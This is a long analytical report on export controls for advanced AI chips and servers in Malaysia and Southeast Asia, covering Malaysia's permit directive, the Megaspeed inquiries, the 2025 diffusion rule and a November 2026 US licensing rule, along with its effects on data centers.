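The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners concludes in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, the seller does not have to give notice, but that MITI might still demand it from everyone. Baker McKenzie raises the same doubt about sales to Chinese technology companies for AI applications, the sales that most worry US officials.

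The law firms have the better argument on the text. The controller issued the directive under section 12, and a directive cannot normally create a duty that the Act does not contain. Courts also tend to read criminal laws narrowly. Paragraph 5 requires a permit after the authorities have received a notice and decided whether to allow the shipment, so the permit makes most sense as the next step for an exporter who already had to give notice under paragraph 3. The ball bearing directive supports this reading, because MITI did not announce that every exporter of ball bearings needed a permit.

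The separate, lighter penalty for people who acted "without knowledge" does not prove MITI's reading of section 12. An exporter can have reasonable grounds for suspicion and fail to notice them, so the penalty would have a use even if the section covered only suspicious sales.

The duty could still apply to some commercial sales. If the Shenzhen developer belonged to a group that supplied missile makers, the seller might have grounds to suspect it was dealing with someone engaged in a restricted activity. According to MITI's FAQ, the duty also arises when the authorities tell an exporter about a risk. The authorities could therefore write to the Johor company before the servers left, if they learned of the sale in time and could connect it to a restricted activity.

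MITI's December 2025 update of the directive still contains both paragraphs. An honest exporter should probably file the form anyway, since waiting 30 days is a smaller burden than a trial over what section 12 means. A smuggler would not file it and might also lie to customs, which is a separate offense under the Customs Act 1967. To prove that offense, prosecutors would not need to show any connection with weapons. It fits the case of the servers seized by officers in June 2026, which were declared as "computer components", better than section 12 does.

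### Imports and use inside Malaysia

The Strategic Trade Act does not control imports, so a company can bring any number of AI servers into Malaysia without a permit. MITI therefore has no permit records of what arrived. Customs has import declarations, but they group AI servers with ordinary ones.

The directive also doesn't regulate how a server is used inside Malaysia. A data center can rent it to a Chinese company, or transfer it to that company's Malaysian subsidiary, without exporting anything. The transfer to the subsidiary can require a US license as an in-country transfer. The engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives would not have needed a permit to take their trained model home, because the directive covers chips and computers but not the models trained on them.

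The rules also leave a gap for brokers. The Act has rules for brokers of listed goods, but the directive covers only exports, transshipment and transit. A broker in Kuala Lumpur who arranges for servers to fly directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen needs no permit under the directive if the servers are not on the main list and never enter Malaysia.

Exporters have to declare strategic goods on their customs forms, and officers can make spot checks. But according to the FAQ, customs will let an export leave while officials evaluate whether it is strategic. If officers did this with AI servers, the servers could reach China before the evaluation was finished. The seizures in June and October 2026 show that officers sometimes stop AI servers from leaving.

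### Permits, prosecutions and the list

When MITI announced the permit, it was also considering adding the chips to the Strategic Items List. Listing them would end the argument about suspicion, because a listed item always needs a permit. MITI had not added them by mid-2026. In April 2026, its *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* still gave 2 June 2025 as the date of the list's latest amendment, six weeks before the directive. On 17 July 2026, Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), described advanced AI chips as "unlisted strategic goods".

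Parliament could also settle the matter by changing the Act. MITI consulted companies on amendments in January 2025, and the law firm Donovan & Ho wrote that the government had proposed changes for 2026.

MITI does not appear to have published how many assessment forms it has received, or how many permits it has granted or refused. There is also no public record of a prosecution under the directive. Permit figures would help explain why Malaysia recorded far fewer server exports to China in 2024 and 2025 than China recorded as imports from Malaysia. If MITI had issued hundreds of permits for China, some of the gap might come from ordinary differences in record-keeping. If it had issued none, any controlled servers that left for China after July 2025 would be much harder to explain.

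### The trade agreement with the United States

The United States and Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 26 October 2025. Its export control terms, in Article 5.2, go well beyond the permit. Hector (2025), writing on a Malaysian blog critical of the agreement, quotes the article as requiring Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US". Malaysia would also have to cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List.

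The US Trade Representative's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, is milder, referring only to cooperation on export controls and investment security. In The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025), MITI said that Malaysia had not needed to amend any law as a condition of signing. That statement leaves open whether Malaysia would have to amend laws later to carry out Article 5.2. Copying the US headquarters test, for example, would probably require an amendment, because section 12 does not depend on where a buyer's parent company is based.

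Malaysia had not ratified the agreement by mid-2026. Five opposition members of parliament had sued the government over it, and in June the government asked the court to throw out the case, according to The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026). In July, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the government would assess the agreement and consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it, as The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reported.

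Johari still wants the United States to honor its side of the agreement. On 1 December 2026 he told parliament that US tariffs on Malaysian goods could reach 28 per cent, although the agreement included a commitment to keep them at or below 19 per cent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, MITI had repeated that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, which strongly suggests that it did not yet consider Article 5.2 binding.

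Malaysia has nevertheless moved towards the article's Entity List terms in one case, by advising data centers not to host Megaspeed or the six companies listed with it.

### The Megaspeed inquiries

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centers and brings in its own servers and chips. On 13 November 2026, MITI said it had never cleared either company. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that MITI officials visit data centers as part of regular monitoring, and that these visits "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared". Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) noted that the ministry did not explain what the companies had supposedly been cleared of.

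MITI was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix's chips had left Malaysia and, if so, whether the shipments had complied with Malaysian law. The ministry also said that companies must obtain a permit before exporting high-performance US chips, but did not mention the suspicion test (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). MITI was considering further controls, according to a separate Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

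Customs officials could find that chips had gone to China without finding a breach of Malaysian law, so a statement that Speedmatrix complied with the law would not mean that its servers had stayed in Malaysia. The directive does not apply to anything that left before 14 July 2025, and Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. To prove a breach involving an earlier shipment, officials would have to show that the servers were fast enough to be on the main list, that Speedmatrix had grounds to suspect a restricted activity, or that someone had lied to customs.

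The police face the same problem with their Strategic Trade Act investigation, which they opened in April 2025, before there was an AI chip directive. MITI leads the inquiry, which also involves customs, the central bank and the tax authority. Bank and tax records could help investigators find out who paid for servers bought through proxy companies. Saifuddin said on 14 November 2026 that such inquiries were "layered" and complex, but he did not say whether the police had found evidence of diversion.

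Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had been more reassuring the day before. According to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips* (2026), Anwar said there was no indication that chips linked to the Megaspeed affair had been exported from Malaysia. This is weak evidence because customs was still checking. Anwar also said neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request to Malaysia about the affair. Saifuddin, however, said the United States had complained through MITI, which was responsible for replying. They could both be right if the US complaint was about diversion through Malaysia in general and Anwar meant a request about Megaspeed.

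On 18 November Johari said that Malaysia was asking Washington how the new US license requirement would work and what it would mean for data centers that serve other companies. He promised to inform all 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The next day his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that the review of past shipments would apply Malaysian law, while data centers that wanted advanced American chips would also have to follow US rules, as Alhadjri and Zain reported.

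## US licensing for Malaysia and Thailand

The license requirement Johari asked Washington about is the third US attempt in two years to control chip sales to Southeast Asia country by country. The first, the diffusion rule of January 2025, would have capped how many chips each country could buy, but the US government dropped it before companies had to comply. The second, a draft rule for Malaysia and Thailand, never took effect in that form. The third, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a license for almost any controlled server going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Within a week, Nvidia had reportedly stopped deliveries to the four Southeast Asian countries.

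### The diffusion rule's caps

The diffusion rule was one of several chip controls that the US government issued around the change of administration, as described in Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). It sorted the world into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under arms embargoes, including China. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were in Tier 2, along with most other countries.

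Each Tier 2 country would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. At about 15,830 TPP per H200, that is roughly 50,000 chips, or 6,200 eight-chip servers. A country could have doubled its quota by making certain commitments to the US government. The rule also provided several ways to export chips outside the quota.

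| Route | Limit | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Country quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP | About 50,000 |
| Country quota after a deal with Washington | 1.58 billion TPP | About 100,000 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million TPP | About 1,700 |
| Approved company based in a Tier 2 country, over two years | 5.06 billion TPP | About 320,000 |
| Approved company based in a Tier 1 country | 7% of its own AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country | Depends on the company |

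Malaysia would have used up its quota quickly. Taiwan recorded $6.45 billion of GPU exports to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025. At $34,000 each, that is about 190,000 chips, nearly four times the basic quota for three years. Some of those goods may have been ordinary graphics hardware, and large American cloud companies could have used a separate licensing route. Even so, a Malaysian company planning a big data center would have needed American approval or a share of the small national quota.

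The quotas were less well suited to stopping smugglers. A company could buy 1,700 chips a year without a license under the small-order route, so ten newly registered companies could together buy 17,000 unless the seller noticed that they were connected.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025 and the rest from 15 January 2026, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Industry, partners and allies had protested, according to Morrison Foerster.

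### The draft of July 2025

After dropping the diffusion rule, the Trump administration turned to narrower controls. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Post-Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy*, links the administration's closer scrutiny of Malaysia and Thailand to surges in chip shipments and heavy investment in data centers there.

Bloomberg reported in early July 2025 that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licenses for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand. The draft did not cover Singapore. It would have let companies based in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping chips to Malaysia and Thailand without a license for a few months after publication. Other exemptions would have protected supply chains, because many chipmakers package their products in Southeast Asia.

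Malaysia announced its own export permit ten days after the report. That August, a former BIS official suggested that Washington might leave Malaysia out of the coming rule because of the permit, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025).

BIS published no rule for Malaysia and Thailand in 2025. Its final rule came 16 months after the draft and included Malaysia on its list. The rule covers three more countries than the draft and gives lasting relief only to American buyers. It also formally repeals the diffusion rule, as the draft would have done.

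### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS changed the regulations for Malaysia and Thailand through an interim final rule that applies to every seller. An interim final rule takes effect at once, while the public comments on it, and stays in force until BIS changes it. BIS can also impose a license requirement by writing to a single company, as the US government did to Nvidia over the H20 in April 2025.

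The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the rule on 16 November and published it three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" other bodies, the Treasury and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence". Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. The scandal may explain why the rule appeared that week, but its main ideas were older, since Washington had been working on licenses for Malaysia and Thailand since at least mid-2025.

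The rule contains two license requirements, which news reports often confuse. The first requires a license to send a controlled chip or server to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Vietnam is not among the five because it was already in a restricted country group.

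The other requirement applies worldwide to data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) is misleading on this point because its summary refers to data centers "in arms-embargoed nations", whereas the rule depends on where the customers have their headquarters.

This second requirement is the bigger legal change. BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note by the law firm Wiley. The new rule keeps much of that position.

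### Chips, exemptions and servers in transit

Both requirements cover chips that meet the performance thresholds, servers containing those chips (including every H200 and Blackwell server), and related software and technology. The H20 falls just outside the thresholds, so the requirement for the five countries does not appear to apply to it.

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made products when it repealed the rest of the diffusion rule, so the license requirements still cover a server flown directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

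Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no license under the country requirement if the seller reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping its data centers in Johor. A Japanese or German company there has no such exemption, although it could buy the same servers without a license for a data center at home. The exemption does not cover the second requirement, so an American cloud company in Johor that plans to rent 200 H200 servers to a Chinese model developer needs a license for them.

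Super Micro's plant in Johor should qualify for the exemption because the company is American. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese company with a plant nearby, would probably have to rely on an exception for manufacturers, which BIS also kept.

Licensing also covers transfers within a country, which could worry lenders. A bank that takes over a bankrupt operator's servers may need US permission to resell them, and the servers are worth less as collateral if only American buyers can get them quickly.

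Under the rule, some shipments that were already in transit have 30 days, until about 19 December, to arrive without a license. A signed order alone does not qualify for this relief, so a server that was still on an assembly line in Taiwan on 19 November needs a license for Malaysia even if the customer had already paid.

### An order for 1,000 servers

If a data center company in Johor ordered 1,000 eight-chip H200 servers, they would cost about $270 million and draw about 10 MW. Their 8,000 chips would have a combined TPP of about 127 million, which would have used 16 per cent of Malaysia's basic quota under the diffusion rule.

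The table shows what the seller needs if it ships the servers shortly before or after 19 November 2026. The "Chinese developer" is an ordinary AI company headquartered in China.

| Buyer and main customer | Shipped 1 November | Shipped 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company serving Southeast Asian customers | No license | License, because of the destination |
| Malaysian company renting all 1,000 to a Chinese developer | Generally no license | License, because of the destination and the customer |
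| American company serving American customers | No license | No license, but the seller must report |
| American company renting all 1,000 to a Chinese developer | Generally no license | License, because of the customer |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | License, with a presumption of denial | License, with a presumption of denial |

The last row did not change because the headquarters test already applied.

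The Malaysian company in the first row has the most reason to complain. It has no Chinese owner or customer, and in early November its supplier could have shipped the whole order after collecting an end-user statement. Now the supplier has to apply to BIS for a license. Under US rules, the government has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for answers from the applicant. If the company could have rented out each chip for $2 an hour, a month's delay would cost it almost $12 million in revenue.

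If BIS grants the license and the company later takes on Chinese customers, it can rent them up to 94 of the servers without crossing the threshold. With B200 servers the limit would be 41, because each chip counts for more than twice as much. These limits apply to access by Chinese companies, so a cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers together instead of giving each its own allowance. It would also have to check its license for stricter conditions.

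Above the threshold, the company needs a second license, which BIS reviews case by case. A Chinese-owned buyer faces a presumption of denial, so US licensing policy is now somewhat more open to a Chinese company renting a server in Johor than to the same company owning one there.

### Nvidia's halt

The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to leave. The newspaper's three sources did not make clear whether the halt was temporary while the companies worked out how to comply, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

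None of the three companies has publicly explained the halt. Reuters said they did not immediately respond to its questions. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026) reported later the same day that Nvidia had declined to comment.

The halt then seems to have spread. Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026), dated 5 December, reports from Taipei that Nvidia had told server suppliers to stop shipments immediately while it adapted to the rule. A temporary hold on shipments that Nvidia had not yet checked is more plausible than the global freeze in the headline. The source is one regional outlet, and a complete stop to worldwide deliveries would be extraordinary for a company with $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue.

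The rule requires licenses for some of these shipments rather than banning them, and it exempts American buyers in all five countries. A company doing only what the rule required would have kept supplying Microsoft in Johor while its partners applied for licenses to supply everyone else. The reports do not mention an exemption for American buyers or list Brazil among the first countries affected, although the rule treats Brazil like the other four.

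Caution about the second requirement is probably part of the explanation. A seller can read the destination off a shipping label, but it has to ask a data center who its customers are and who owns them. It has to do this for data centers everywhere, which would also explain a halt beyond Southeast Asia. Nvidia also had its own reason to be careful, because investigators were already looking at its sales to Megaspeed and a shipment to the wrong customer in late November would have been very hard to defend.

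A pause costs Nvidia little compared with what it costs its customers in Johor. Malaysia imported $17.64 billion of computers of all kinds in 2025, or about $1.5 billion a month. Even if all of these had been Nvidia servers, the monthly total would be less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia now earns in a month. Nvidia can probably sell the same chips elsewhere, while a customer with a half-equipped data center has no such alternative.

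### Projects, lenders and governments

The first measurable effects were on finance. Bankers said about half of Malaysia's pending data center deals had stalled. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times report, also mentions banks halting finance and quotes an executive's complaint that there was no guidance on how to apply for a license. The stalled deals could still go ahead, as lenders may be waiting to see whether the first applications succeed.

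Thailand suspended construction on all 49 of its data center projects. The American chip rule may be only part of the reason, because Thailand was also raising its environmental standards for data centers, according to Thailand Business News.

Before the rule, Knight Frank forecast that running capacity in Johor would reach 1,740 MW in 2027, up from 1,110 MW in August 2026. If half of the additional 630 MW were for AI servers at 10 kilowatts each, operators would need roughly 31,500 servers, costing about $8.5 billion. Servers ordered by American companies need no license unless they serve large Chinese customers. Most of the risk from the rule therefore falls on local, Chinese and other foreign operators, and on developers who have built data halls for them. Estimates of the region's China-linked capacity vary too much to say how many projects depend on Chinese customers.

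Operators that already have large Chinese customers also face the license deadline of 17 February 2027. A 90-day review starting the day the rule took effect would end on that date, so an operator that waited for guidance before applying may not get an answer in time.

Governments in the region have mostly responded with questions about the rule. Singapore was reviewing it by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026), and its prime minister later offered to help with American checks. Malaysia asked for clarification on behalf of its data centers. Thai officials played down the effect, pointing to a small share of chip imports.

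They have a strong reason to be polite. In the rule, Washington warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the possible consequences include import restrictions, further license requirements, a lower status under US export rules, and Entity List entries for the people and companies involved. Malaysia is already worried about American tariffs, and restrictions on its exports could do far more damage than a shortage of servers. The threat also pressures Malaysia and Singapore to police a foreign rule that both say they do not enforce.

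### Whole countries or named companies

BIS required licenses for five countries on 19 November and filed the Entity List additions for Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November.

Supporters of the broad rule see it as long overdue. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule closed loopholes China had exploited "for years". The criminal cases offer considerable support for this view. The Super Micro defendants allegedly moved servers worth a great deal of money within weeks, while Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for well over a year after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Officials can only list companies they already suspect, and a smuggler can quickly register a new one.

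A license requirement applies whether or not anyone suspects the buyer. BIS must review even the first order from an unknown company before the servers leave, and the reviewing official earns nothing from the sale. If the servers later turn up in Shanghai, investigators will also have a signed statement naming the intended user.

The case for naming companies is that the new rule makes all non-American buyers wait because some of them lied. Foreign governments made much the same complaint about the diffusion rule. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records over two years is small compared with Malaysia's computer imports in 2025 alone. The true amount of diversion could be higher, but most of the servers likely stayed where their buyers said they would. BIS also says it wants the world to adopt American technology, and a Malaysian company that cannot tell its bank when its Nvidia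 servers will arrive has a reason to consider Chinese ones.

Licensing also depends on how well officials can check what applicants tell them. The buyers in the Super Micro case allegedly produced false leases and dummy servers. People willing to do that would not be deterred by a license application, and an official in Washington reading a convincing lease may know less about Johor than the salesperson did. Smugglers can also change routes. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that one group sent servers to China through Japan, which the country requirement does not cover. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, but would then be reacting to each new route, as BIS does with each new company.

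The exemption for American companies is another weak point. It is reasonable for Microsoft, which has a great deal to lose by breaking the rules, but less so for a small Delaware-registered company with three employees and a rented data hall in Johor, which could qualify if BIS accepts that its headquarters is in the United States. The reports that sellers must file will help only if someone reads them and visits the sites.

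The evidence from Malaysia makes the country-wide license requirement defensible, because listing individual companies was too slow and the alleged buyers were too easy to replace. The case for Thailand depends more on one alleged customer, Company-1, which BIS could have listed by name. But Company-1 had reportedly bought $2.5 billion of servers before its orders were put on hold, so listing it would have come late.

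BIS could keep the license requirement but exempt data centers that let inspectors switch on machines, match serial numbers and see customer contracts. Many honest buyers could then receive several years of servers without a separate license for each order. The diffusion rule had a similar exemption for approved companies, which ended along with the quotas. For a Malaysian operator that follows the rules, two unannounced visits a year would probably be less of a burden than a three-month wait for every shipment.
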